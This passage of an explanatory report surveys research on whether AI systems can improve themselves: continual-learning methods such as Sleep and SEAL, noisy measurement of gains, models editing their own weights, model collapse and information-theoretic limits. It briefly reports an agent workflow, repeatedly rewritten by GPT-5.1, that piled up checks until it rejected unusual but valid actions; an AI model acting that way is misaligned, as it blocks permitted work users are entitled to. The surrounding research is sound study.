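3. It trains only this expert, so that the model with the updated fast block can reproduce what the model knew before the update.
4. It applies the update and clears any experts that the fast block gained during earlier periods of sleep, which frees that space for new lessons.

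The third step is a form of distillation, with the model before the update as the teacher. The system receives little or no outside data during sleep, so the teacher generates the training text. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. It also practices continuing passages the teacher generated, and receives a reward when its continuation is close to the teacher's in meaning and wording.

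A second stage, which the researchers call dreaming, rehearses and extends the new knowledge. The model writes practice material about what it has recently learned, while a randomly chosen expert brings in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the examples that seem most useful, along with a few random ones. It trains separate copies of the model on them and rewards the model for writing examples that improve a copy's performance. Dreaming builds on SEAL, an earlier method in which a model learns to write its own training data.

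### What Sleep has achieved

The clearest test of forgetting used two languages absent from the model's pretraining, Manchu and Kalamang. The model studied one after the other, then translated phrases from each into English. With three consolidation stages, it did almost as well as when it studied only one language. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of what it had gained, and a model trained with supervised fine-tuning severely forgot at least one language.

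In the test where categories arrived over time, Sleep was the most accurate method on all three datasets, ahead of EWC and the original Hope. The datasets had between 70 and 150 categories, such as kinds of customer request.

Another experiment trained a model on 200 passages and asked it questions about them without showing it the text. It answered 46.2% correctly, up from 31.9% before training and slightly ahead of SEAL's 43.2%. Without the practice material from dreaming, it got 36.2%, so most of the improvement came from that material. The model studied all the passages in one training run, so this result doesn't show that it could learn 200 passages one after another.

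Adding experts had a smaller effect in the one experiment that isolated it. With added experts, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 79.2% on a mathematics competition, compared with 78.2% without them, and the gaps on two other competitions were similar. These tests measured reasoning after a single round of training. Adding experts may matter more when a model has to retain a long series of lessons.

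The experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Sleep took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning for the same number of training steps, but supervised fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as Sleep to reach the same mathematics scores.

Sleep meets part of Liu's challenge, because the model writes its own practice material and gains new weights for what it learns. But the researchers still chose the tasks, the tests and the update schedule.

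### How many tasks in a row?

The longest sequences are short compared with what a self-improving system might need:

| Method | New tasks learned in sequence | Model size | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Categories added over time, with lower accuracy than Sleep | 3 or 8 billion | Two extra stored numbers per weight |
| Replay of stored data | 1 | Up to 1.27 billion | Access to old data |
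| Self-generated replay | 4 | 2 million | Generating old examples |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 3 billion (language) or 7 billion (robot control) | Many attempts and a way to score them |
| Self-distillation | 3 | 7 billion | 2.5 times the computation |
| Growing the network | 1 | 1 billion | 30% to 60% more parameters |
| Nested Learning without sleep | Categories added over time, with lower accuracy than Sleep | 3 or 8 billion | A new model design |
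| Sleep | 2 languages, and categories added over time | 3 or 8 billion | About four times as long per step |

Separate LoRA adapters don't fit this comparison because a system can add one for each task without changing the others. The number of tasks it can handle therefore depends on storage and on choosing the right adapter.

Tests on short sequences of tasks can't rule out a small loss that builds up. Suppose a model loses 1% of its remaining old ability with each new task. After three tasks it still has 97%, and the loss could easily be too small to distinguish from benchmark noise. After 100 tasks it has 37%. Real losses may not build up like this, since replay can restore old skills and related tasks can reinforce each other. A test with dozens of successive tasks would help show whether they do.

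### Does any method remove the capacity limit?

EWC, replay and on-policy training can reduce interference, but they don't add weights. Nested Learning spreads knowledge across blocks that update at different speeds, but its total capacity is also fixed.

Adapters and growing networks can raise the limit by adding weights. Sleep can too, depending on how developers build it. Changing a network's size during training is awkward, so Behrouz and colleagues suggest including the extra experts from the start and keeping them switched off until the model needs them. With this design, the original problem returns once the model is using all the extra experts.

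The reserve could last a long time. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, an expert with a width of 64 has about 524,000 parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about a million bits, or the facts about some 20,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Adding about 15,000 such experts would double the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. If the model used only a few of them for each token, it would do little extra computation, but it would need more memory and a reliable way to pick the right experts.

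## What happens when a model repeatedly trains or edits itself?

In most of these experiments, researchers chose what the model should learn. A self-improving system would have to produce its own training data or change its own weights directly. For its gains to accumulate, each round would also have to start from the previous round's model. Some prominent experiments instead return to the original model every time, so they show that a model can improve itself once, but not that it can build on that improvement.

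### A model that writes its own training data

Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced SEAL in 2025. In its inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes study material about it, such as a list of facts that follow from the text, and is then fine-tuned on that material. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the model for material that makes the fine-tuned copy better at answering questions.

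SEAL discards the fine-tuned weights after each episode, as Zhang and Li point out in *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026). The model gets better at writing study material but doesn't keep what it learned from each passage.

Zweiger and colleagues also tested what happens when the model keeps its updates. They updated the model on one passage after another, retesting it on the earlier passages each time. Its accuracy on those passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated but did not collapse. They had not trained the model to retain old material, so the decline resembles the forgetting seen in ordinary fine-tuning.

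### How noise can pass for self-improvement

Harmon and colleagues corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but a model's answers can also vary by chance on open-ended questions.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by testing the same model twice with no training in between. They gave Qwen3-8B 200 mathematics problems and set it to choose the most probable token at every step, which should produce the same answers each time. Yet the model appeared to have learned six problems and forgotten nine. The main cause was batching, in which a server processes many requests together. When they repeated the comparison with one request at a time, changed results fell from 16 to 4.

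To solve this, they collected 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as lost only if the model initially solved it at least half the time and later solved it less than 41% of the time. Under this rule, the untrained model appeared to lose one problem and learn none. They also put an untrained model through every later test to see how many changes would appear without training.

Claims about new abilities have a similar weakness. One common method counts a problem as newly solvable if the original model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeds at least once. When Xu and colleagues applied this rule to two tests of the same model, with no training in between, the model seemed to have learned to solve 7 of 25 competition problems. It had solved each of the seven only once in 128 attempts.

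Limits on answer length can mislead researchers too. One model trained on a stronger model's answers picked up its wordy style, which raised the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 16.5% to 65.3%. Since unfinished answers counted as wrong, the study's most effective training method appeared to do the most damage.

### Three rounds of self-training

With these controls in place, Xu and colleagues ran several self-training loops on Qwen3-8B. In each of three rounds, the model attempted 256 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned a LoRA adapter on some of its answers. One loop used STaR, which keeps answers that match an answer key. Another had no answer key and kept the answers that agreed with the majority of the model's eight attempts at each problem.

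The researchers then tested the models on 1,163 problems, mostly ones that the original model solved only some of the time. STaR raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems it had previously solved. With the majority-vote loop, the model lost 88. An untrained model tested the same number of times typically appeared to lose 8, so most of the losses were real. In more than half of them, the success rate fell by more than an untrained model's ever changed between two tests. The researchers chose these problems to make losses easy to see, so the loss rate on ordinary problems would probably be lower.

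Whether the gains exceeded the losses depended partly on the random seed. Across three runs with different seeds, STaR lost between 0.45 and 0.74 problems for every problem it gained. The majority-vote loop lost 0.55 in one run, but 1.33 and 1.53 in the other two, where average accuracy fell.

Self-training did little for harder problems. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the majority-vote loop changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +3.3 points, while training on a stronger model's answers raised it by 13 to 16 points. Of 22 problems that the original model almost never solved, self-training improved results on at most 2 per run, while training on the stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11. This suggests that self-training mainly made the model more reliable at things it could already do. The result comes from short training runs on one model, and the comparison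 was inconclusive for the ten problems that the original model never solved.

A loop can also fail while its training signal improves, so monitoring only the signal's quality can miss the breakdown. Xu and colleagues used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, and all three runs evaluated on AIME ended in endless repetition. In one run, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, while the share of test answers that ran out of tokens rose from 47% to 96%.

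### Forgetting can happen outside the weights

AI agents can also improve by changing the software and stored text around a model. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared changes to an agent's weights, skill library, memory and workflow (the instructions and sequence of steps it follows). For each kind of change, they ran an ordinary version and one designed to protect earlier abilities.

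In the experiment on weights, two small models trained on their own correct answers about anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. Their accuracy on earlier subjects fell as they trained on later ones. After all three subjects, the version protected by a penalty like the one in EWC scored higher than the unprotected version, by 0.8 to 1.2 points with a 600-million-parameter Qwen model and by 0.1 to 1.4 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

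The fixed-size skill library contained written methods for solving mathematics problems. When it was full, the agent deleted the methods it used least. As the agent moved from algebra to geometry and then number theory, new methods displaced older ones that were still useful. Merging similar methods and protecting useful ones raised final scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points. Protecting useful memories similarly reduced the average loss from 2.3% to 0.7%.

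The largest difference came from workflows. The agent started with a workflow suited to simple customer-service tasks, and GPT-5.1 repeatedly rewrote it to fix failures on complex ones. In the ordinary version, which didn't have to preserve the original workflow's main features, the workflow accumulated so many checks that it began to reject unusual but valid actions. Its final average score on the simple tasks was 41.8%, compared with 52.8% for a version that did have to preserve them.

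These comparisons don't show exactly how much the agents forgot. The main results give final scores for the ordinary and protected versions, but no starting scores or error bars. The differences for weights and skills are small enough that noise could account for some of them. The protected workflow also scored 9.5 points higher on the complex tasks, so at least part of its advantage came from better rewriting rather than better retention.

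Still, the experiments show that moving knowledge out of the weights doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. A library of fixed size can fill up, and a workflow can get worse with each repair. These losses are easier to avoid than those caused by changes across billions of weights, because developers can enlarge the library or restore an old copy of the workflow.

### Can a model choose what to protect?

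Before using replay, someone has to decide which old abilities to rehearse. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tested whether the model could help decide. They gave it a "task bank" of short descriptions and examples of earlier tasks, such as arithmetic word problems and general-knowledge questions. A frozen copy of the model wrote practice questions and answers for these tasks, and the researchers mixed them with the new training data. They then tested the model on four tasks that were not part of the replay.

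In one experiment, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned to identify opinions in Chinese text. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average accuracy on four other tasks by 4.3 points, and rehearsing only one of them barely helped. Rehearsing all four prevented the loss and raised average accuracy by 1.1 points. The model learned the new task equally well in every case.

The 4-billion-parameter model was also fairly good at choosing which tasks to rehearse. When it was told what it would learn next and could pick only two tasks from the bank, it kept 95.7% of its earlier correct answers on the other tasks, compared with 92.9% when the two tasks were chosen at random. Models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters did no better than random choice.

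When the amount of training is fixed, rehearsing old tasks reduces how much a model improves on the new one. In another experiment, replacing 59 of 256 medical questions with practice on old tasks reduced the largest drop on any other task from 1.6 points to 0.7, but it cut the gain in medicine from 1.2 points to 0.5.

Cho and colleagues also tracked individual answers, as Harmon and colleagues did. After one round of medical training, 3.56% of answers on the other tasks changed from right to wrong and 3.61% changed from wrong to right, so average accuracy stayed almost the same. Some of these changes may be noise like that in the untrained Qwen3-8B, though the two studies used different tests.

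Each of these experiments updated the model only once. They show that a model can help protect itself during one round of learning, but not whether the remaining losses would build up over many rounds.

### When one model edits another

On November 2, 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT described an alternative to training, in which a language model reads another network's weights and rewrites some of them. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million parameters. Astra could analyze the weights with Python and run the small model up to 50 times, but it couldn't use gradients. It changed 131,072 weights (0.016% of the total), and the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

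The small model's main problem was that it rarely finished its answers. It would repeat itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, which happened in 93% of its answers before the edit and 33% afterward. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, examined how the edit worked. Astra had found a direction $u$ in the model's internal representations that was associated with repetition. In two layers, it changed the weights of 64 units so that their weight matrix $W$ became

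$$W' = W - 6\,u u^{\mathsf T} W$$

The term $u u^{\mathsf T} W$ is the part of the units' output that points along $u$. Subtracting it once would remove that part, so subtracting it six times reverses it and makes it five times as large. These units had pushed along $u$ 40% to 56% more strongly in answers that got stuck than in answers that finished. The edit therefore turned a push toward repetition into a stronger push away from it.

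The model already had most of the mathematical ability it needed. Syed found that the unedited model scored 41.0% with its long written reasoning switched off. The test settings were different, but this suggests that most of the 40-point gain came from letting the model finish. The MIT researchers also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck. Astra raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the experiment.

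Training also fixed the repetition. Syed trained just 140 of the small model's weights on the model's own correct answers, which took minutes on one graphics chip. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model's score rose from 15.4% to 39.0%.

The MIT researchers also tested how well the edited model followed instructions, and its score rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, IT之家 reports. This test would reveal some kinds of damage, but not lost facts or languages. Syed looked for side effects by testing the edited model with its written reasoning switched off. Its MATH-500 score fell from 41.0% to 37.2%, which could be due to chance, while its scores on simpler mathematics and on coding rose slightly.

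Results varied widely when other researchers repeated the approach. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra make 16 separate attempts to improve Qwen models, each starting from the original weights. Three attempts to improve the same small model's mathematics raised its score by 29, 5 and 27 points. In six of the 16 attempts, Astra kept the original model. Edits for one task sometimes improved performance on other tasks and sometimes reduced it.

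Gains were much smaller in a model with 9 billion parameters, which had fewer obvious faults. One edit appeared to raise the model's mathematics score by 30 points on the practice problems, but its score on new problems fell from 97.7% to 97.4%, and Astra discarded the edit.

In all these experiments, a powerful model repaired a much smaller one. Hindustan Times notes in *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that the repaired models were thousands of times smaller than Astra and had relatively simple flaws. Recursive self-improvement would require a model to improve the system that makes the edits.

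### When a model edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, edit its own weights. In each session, the model saw its graded answers to practice problems, examined its weights and internal states, and tested possible changes. It could not use gradients or any other training method. The researchers' software tested each edit on a separate set of problems before the model decided whether to submit it.

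They reported eight such sessions. The model withdrew its edits in five and submitted one edit in each of the other three. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by 4.0 points. The first raised it by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

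Each session started from the original weights, so these gains did not accumulate. Each new edit the model submitted replaced the previous one instead of building on it. The original model was also the editor every time, so an improved model never edited itself. The eight sessions were therefore separate attempts at one round of improvement rather than a recursive loop. Fan and colleagues suggest that future work could let the edited model run the next session.

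The successful edits again seem to have helped mainly by letting the model finish its answers. In an earlier session, 80.5% of the model's practice answers hit the 4,096-token limit, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The 6.6-point gain came from adding 0.5 to one setting in each of the model's linear-attention layers, which need less computation than standard transformer attention. After this edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens.

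Smaller models were much worse at editing themselves. A 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and a 4-billion-parameter model withdrew edits that had broken it. A 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The main results for the self-edited 27-billion-parameter model cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether it lost other abilities. Fan and colleagues did test image questions, but in a separate experiment where the model repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself.

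### Five generations of edits that build on each other

Zhang and Li ran a recursive loop. In each generation, Qwen3.8-27B made eight attempts to edit its own weights without gradients. The researchers scored the candidates on 500 mathematics problems whose text the model never saw. If the best candidate beat the current model, they merged its edit into the weights, and the edited model wrote the next round of edits.

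Accuracy on the selection problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45% over the first four generations, which added 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points. No candidate in the fifth generation improved on the current model. On another 500 problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

The gain was probably smaller on the second set because picking the best of eight candidates favors lucky ones. Even if none of the eight edits had any real effect, the best would appear to improve the model by about 1.4 times the typical random error in one candidate's score. The third generation's gain of 0.1 points amounts to two more correct answers out of 2,000, with four answers to each of 500 problems. A lucky score also raises the score that the next generation has to beat, so the slowdown may be partly an artifact of selection.

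The 1.45-point improvement on the second set is better evidence, but the main results don't include a confidence interval for it or a comparison with a model that received meaningless edits. Zhang and Li's loop shows that a model can keep editing itself after earlier edits, with a small total gain. They tested only mathematics, so the effect on the model's other abilities is unknown.

### Do the losses cancel the gains?

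The longest of these self-improvement loops ran for only a few rounds:

| Experiment | Rounds | Change in mathematics accuracy | Measured losses | Did each round build on the last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, in Xu and colleagues | 3 | Up 5.6 to 6.9 points | 106 of 1,163 problems in one run | Yes |
| Majority vote, in Xu and colleagues | 3 | Between −2.8 and +4.0 points | 88 of 1,163 problems in one run | Yes |
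| Fan and colleagues | 8 sessions | Up 6.6 points | Main results cover only mathematics | No |
| Zhang and Li | 5 | Up 1.45 points | Not tested outside mathematics | Yes |

These results support a mild version of the claim that new training erases old knowledge. Self-training caused real losses within mathematics, the subject the model was practicing, even when average accuracy rose. But the self-training loops that showed these losses had no safeguards against them. The experiments with task banks suggest that replay would have prevented some of the damage, so the losses don't show that erasure is unavoidable.

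The evidence is weaker for the argument's conclusion that losses offset gains until the loop stalls. STaR gained more problems than it lost in all three runs. The majority-vote loop lost more than it gained in two of three runs, so losses can outweigh gains when a model has no reliable way to check its answers. Three rounds are too few to show whether the balance worsens over time.

Zhang and Li's loop made no progress in its fifth generation. Forgetting could be the reason, but progress also stops when a system can't find any more improvements. The successful edits in the other experiments mostly fixed one fault, unfinished answers, which a model can only fix once.

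Their loop also accepted an edit only if it raised the score on a fixed test. Apart from measurement noise, such a loop can't lower its overall score, because it rejects any edit that loses more on the test than it gains. It can still lose abilities that the test doesn't measure. If the test measured AI research, losing those other abilities would limit the loop's progress only if its research later came to depend on them.

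## Can a model keep learning from its own output?

A self-training loop might stall even if the network had unlimited capacity and never forgot anything. A model that trains only on its own text gets no new facts, and each round of copying may lose some of the old ones. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes successive generations of such models as carrying less and less information.

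The claim that a closed loop adds nothing rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be a fact about the world, $Y$ the data a model has, and $Z$ anything the model computes from $Y$ without further input. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A reader's comment on the forum post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives a simple case: if you haven't seen how a coin landed, you can't find out by building a more intelligent successor.

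### How rare cases disappear

Model collapse is the loss of variety and rare cases when models train over generations on model-made data, also called synthetic data. Suppose 1 in 100 medical reports describes a certain rare disease. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 100 reports, and a second model trains only on those. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

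If that happens, the second model never learns that the disease exists, and neither does any model after it. If one report mentions the disease, the second model assigns it the correct 1% probability, and the third has the same 37% risk of missing it. If two or three reports mention it, the second model overestimates how common the disease is, which makes it more likely to survive the next round. The probability that the disease has vanished is 53% after two rounds and about 84% after ten.

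A larger sample makes this disease less likely to disappear, but rarer diseases remain at risk. With 10,000 reports per round, a disease that appears in 1 report in 10,000 has the same 37% risk. The example assumes that each model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly. Real language models give some probability to things they have never seen, so a disease missing from one sample can still appear in later output.

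Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, calculate how quickly this kind of copying reduces diversity, measured as the chance that two random draws differ. With $N$ samples per round, each round removes on average a fraction $1/N$ of the remaining diversity. With 100 samples, 90% of the diversity remains after ten rounds, but the rare disease has probably disappeared by then. A broad measure of diversity can therefore stay high long after rare cases have started to disappear.

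The frequencies also drift at random. In any single chain of models, nothing returns the disease's frequency to 1%. The average across many repetitions of the experiment stays at 1%, because in a few of them the disease becomes much more common than it should be.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They found that training indiscriminately on model-generated content caused irreversible defects, as rare events vanished and the models' behavior narrowed. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a simplified statistical model to show that collapse is unavoidable when the training data are entirely synthetic. They also estimated how much synthetic data a developer can mix with real data without causing collapse.

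### Adding synthetic data to the original data

In many early experiments, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. Developers have little reason to do this, since they can keep the old data and add to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two approaches by training language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and the next model started from random weights.

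When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose with every generation. By the eighth, a 125-million-parameter model was producing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell.

The accumulating datasets were also larger, which might have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers tried entirely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so both the original data and the amount of data mattered.

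A simpler case shows why. Suppose each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data produced by the previous one. Under replacement, every round adds the same amount of squared error. If the synthetic dataset is $i$ times larger in round $i$, that round adds only $1/i$ as much. If the original data stay in the mixture, each new batch is one of $i$ equal parts, so its noise has a weight of $1/i$ and adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. Taking the first model's error as 1, the totals are:

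| Training data for each new model | Total error | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic dataset only | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 10 | 100 |
| Growing dataset, all synthetic | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all synthetic data so far | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Only the last total has a limit, which is about 1.64.

Accumulation doesn't always work this well. In an experiment with generated faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error kept rising slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows mathematically that accumulation protects sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models still collapse severely.

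"Collapse" can also mean that a model's error stops falling, rather than that it rises without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This result is compatible with the table, because error can stop falling and still stay bounded. But a self-improving system needs its error to keep falling.

### A proof about loops with no outside signal

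Zenil and colleagues explain why avoiding collapse is not enough. They treat each generation as a probability distribution over possible texts. A successor $R$ trains on text from its predecessor $Q$, with no goal except to predict that text. Its average error is

$$H(Q) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q \parallel R)$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the predecessor's text, which the successor can't change. The second is zero only when $R = Q$, so a perfectly trained successor is an exact copy. Imperfect training produces a different model, but nothing in the training goal makes that model better than its predecessor. When samples are finite, the differences include the loss of diversity and random drift seen in the disease example.

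The researchers then let a share $\alpha_t$ of the training in round $t$ come from a fixed outside source. After $t$ rounds, the fraction of the model's original discrepancy from that source that remains is

$$\beta_t = (1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1})$$

With a constant share of 1%, 37% of the discrepancy remains after 100 rounds. The discrepancy can disappear even if the share shrinks toward zero. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the discrepancy remains after 99 rounds. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of it never disappears. The discrepancy disappears if the shares add up to infinity, provided the samples are large enough to keep random noise small.

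The first version of the paper, *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (January 2026), treated a vanishing share of outside data as enough to make a loop degenerate. The revised version describes that condition as too strong and applies the result to loops in which no outside signal has a lasting effect.

The first version also claimed that scenarios for a technological singularity, or runaway AI progress, meet the condition. That would follow only if a system working without people had no access to evidence. The revised version rejects this assumption, noting that an autonomous scientific agent could read instruments, run experiments and have its conjectures checked independently. Similarly, an automated AI lab would train models, test them and time them on real chips, and its own expectations would not determine the results.

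In the revised paper's subtitle, Zenil and colleagues still claim that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models. They include neural networks that do this. They describe recent systems, including Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical and as better candidates for this kind of work. The proof therefore rules out improvement by pure imitation, which few accounts of self-improving AI rely on.

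### What a checker adds

A model can improve by training on its own output if something reliable selects which outputs to keep. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem 20% of the time. A successor that perfectly matched its output would do the same. But if a proof checker first removes every wrong answer, a successor that perfectly matches what remains will be right every time, even though the original model wrote all the training text.

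A checker that makes mistakes can still help, but how much depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the checker accepts all the correct answers and a tenth of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 20 correct and 8 wrong, so after one round the model is right 71% of the time. If the checker's mistakes are random, a second round raises this to 96%. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, the second round removes none of them and the model stays at 71%.

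A model tends to repeat its own errors, so the same wrong answers can win each time it takes a majority vote among its answers. This may help explain why Xu and colleagues' majority-vote loop did worse than the one with an answer key.

Some outside signals, such as proof checkers and many code tests, apply fixed rules. A model with unlimited computing power could predict their results, but real models can't, which is why these signals are useful. Experiments and user feedback provide information that no amount of computation could, such as whether a new training method works on a model nobody has trained before. Users are also the easiest of these sources to mislead, since they may approve an answer that merely sounds right.

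A system can check many results of AI research, including prediction error on held-out text, running time and memory use. It is harder to judge whether a research direction is promising. Zenil and colleagues regard this as the difficult case, because a system that keeps broadening its abilities may have to improve its evaluator too. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) adds that a system would need to test for intelligence above its own level, and that small bugs its tests miss could accumulate across generations.

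Methods such as debate can raise a model's accuracy without external supervision, sometimes to the level reached by training on correct answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) attributes these gains to a search for behavior that is consistent across many questions and has a short description. Resolving conflicts between a model's answers to related questions can remove errors. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the model already had the information and was using it badly. But it suggests that the gains end when the model has resolved the inconsistencies it can find.

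### Where the gains from synthetic data come from

Zitong Yang's Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), reports three kinds of gains. In the first part, a language model turns a small collection of specialized documents into a much larger and more varied one, and a model learns the documents' content through further training on the larger collection. Although the synthetic text contains no more facts than its source, it restates them in varied ways, which provides the repetition that helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models store facts efficiently.

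The second part starts with a fixed amount of human text. A model learns to generate additional pretraining data from that text and then does better at pretraining, without help from an existing instruction-tuned model. This rules out the common explanation that a stronger model supplied the knowledge. Here too, the human text stays part of the process, so the result fits the research on accumulation.

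In the third part, AI proposes changes to training algorithms and software runs them as experiments. Yang reports that this search can cover more configurations than human researchers could by hand. Because the experiments provide an outside signal, this part most resembles an AI system training a better successor.

None of the three methods is a closed loop in the sense of the proof. They show that synthetic data can help a model get more out of limited human data and that AI can generate useful candidates for testing, but not that the gains continue over many generations.

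### Mahoney's bound

An older argument against self-improvement uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Matt Mahoney, writing on a mailing list about the singularity, wanted a formal model of recursive self-improvement. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he excluded systems that receive outside information on how to improve. His later definition, as Yampolskiy describes it, has a program $P_1$ write $P_2$, which writes $P_3$, and so on, with each program better than the last at a fixed goal. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the $n$th program grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$:

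$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + O(\log n)$$

This is because anyone with the first program and the number $n$ can reproduce the $n$th program by running the process. Writing down $n$ takes about 20 bits for a million generations and 30 for a billion. Yampolskiy concludes that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because complexity is a poor measure of ability. In the same discussion, Peter de Blanc described a machine that copies itself and raises a serial number each time. Some of its descendants must be more complex than the original, but none is more capable. McCabe (2008) replied with the opposite case of a billion computers, which can do far more work than one but are not much more complex, since a short program can describe the repetition.

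Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that if a few equations determine everything that happens in a universe, then by this measure the whole universe, including every civilization in it, is no more complex than the equations. Yet a system can raise its complexity by absorbing random bits, which teach it nothing.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program can list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms, so a list of the first million adds only about 20 bits to the complexity of the axioms. But a mathematician who has the list can use results that might otherwise take years to find. The commenter who gave the coin example similarly compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after $10^{20}$ games. The two programs differ only by the few characters that set the number of games, but only the version that has played $10^{20}$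 games is ready to play well.

Zenil and colleagues express the difference in bits. Suppose one of 1,024 boxes contains a prize. Together, the contents of the boxes provide 10 bits of information about its location. A learner that has opened half of them has gained 5.5 bits on average, and one that has opened them all has gained 10. The information in the boxes never changed, but the learner had to do the work of opening them to get it.

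A learner with limited computing power can also benefit from patterns that aren't explicit in the underlying rules. Finzi and colleagues use the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules determine how cells on a grid turn on and off. These rules produce moving shapes, and a learner that can't simulate every cell can make predictions by learning how the shapes behave.

The bound therefore leaves plenty of room for a system to improve at mathematics, programming and other work where searching with known rules can produce new results. It limits what a system can learn about the outside world without receiving information from it. But Mahoney's definition of recursive self-improvement excludes outside information, and in a message that Denis (2008) quotes, he lists machine learning among the things that don't count. So the bound doesn't apply to AI systems that train on new data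 or run experiments.

### Would self-generated replay wear out?

Self-generated replay protects old abilities with text written by a frozen copy of the model. Anything the copy doesn't write about gets no direct protection. If each round's model writes the replay text for the next round, and the developer keeps no older text, the process starts to resemble the experiments on model collapse.

Two differences should slow the decline. First, in replay, the new model starts with the old one's weights, so it keeps knowledge missing from the sample until other training disturbs it. The models in the TinyStories experiment started from random weights and could learn only what was in their data. Second, if the frozen copy gives the rare disease a probability of 1% at some point in a report, a KL penalty helps to preserve that probability, even if the report names a different disease. The penalty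 can't help if the copy never writes a report in which the disease might come up.

Nobody seems to have tested whether these differences are enough over many generations. Marek and colleagues tried only four tasks in a row. The closest longer test is the one with entirely synthetic datasets, where models got worse even though the datasets grew each time.

Developers could reduce the risk by saving the replay text from every round, along with any original data they have. The saved text can come from a model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, and keeping it still prevented collapse in the language models. Text from the first frozen copy could serve the same purpose, but it would protect only what it contains.

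## Can notes, retrieval and long contexts replace learning in the weights?

Forgetting and limited capacity hold back a self-improving system only if it has to store what it learns in its weights. Classical research on continual learning assumed that it does, as the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out, but AI systems now also build up abilities in the text and software around the model. If the text and software are enough, a system could keep improving between one model and the next without changing its weights.

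### How a frozen model can learn

A frozen model can still learn from the text in its context, which is called in-context learning. If the context explains an invented word, the model can use that word correctly a few lines later, because its layers draw on the earlier tokens when they process each new one. OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated in-context learning in 2020. *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a form of continual learning and studies how well models retain earlier tasks when new ones follow.

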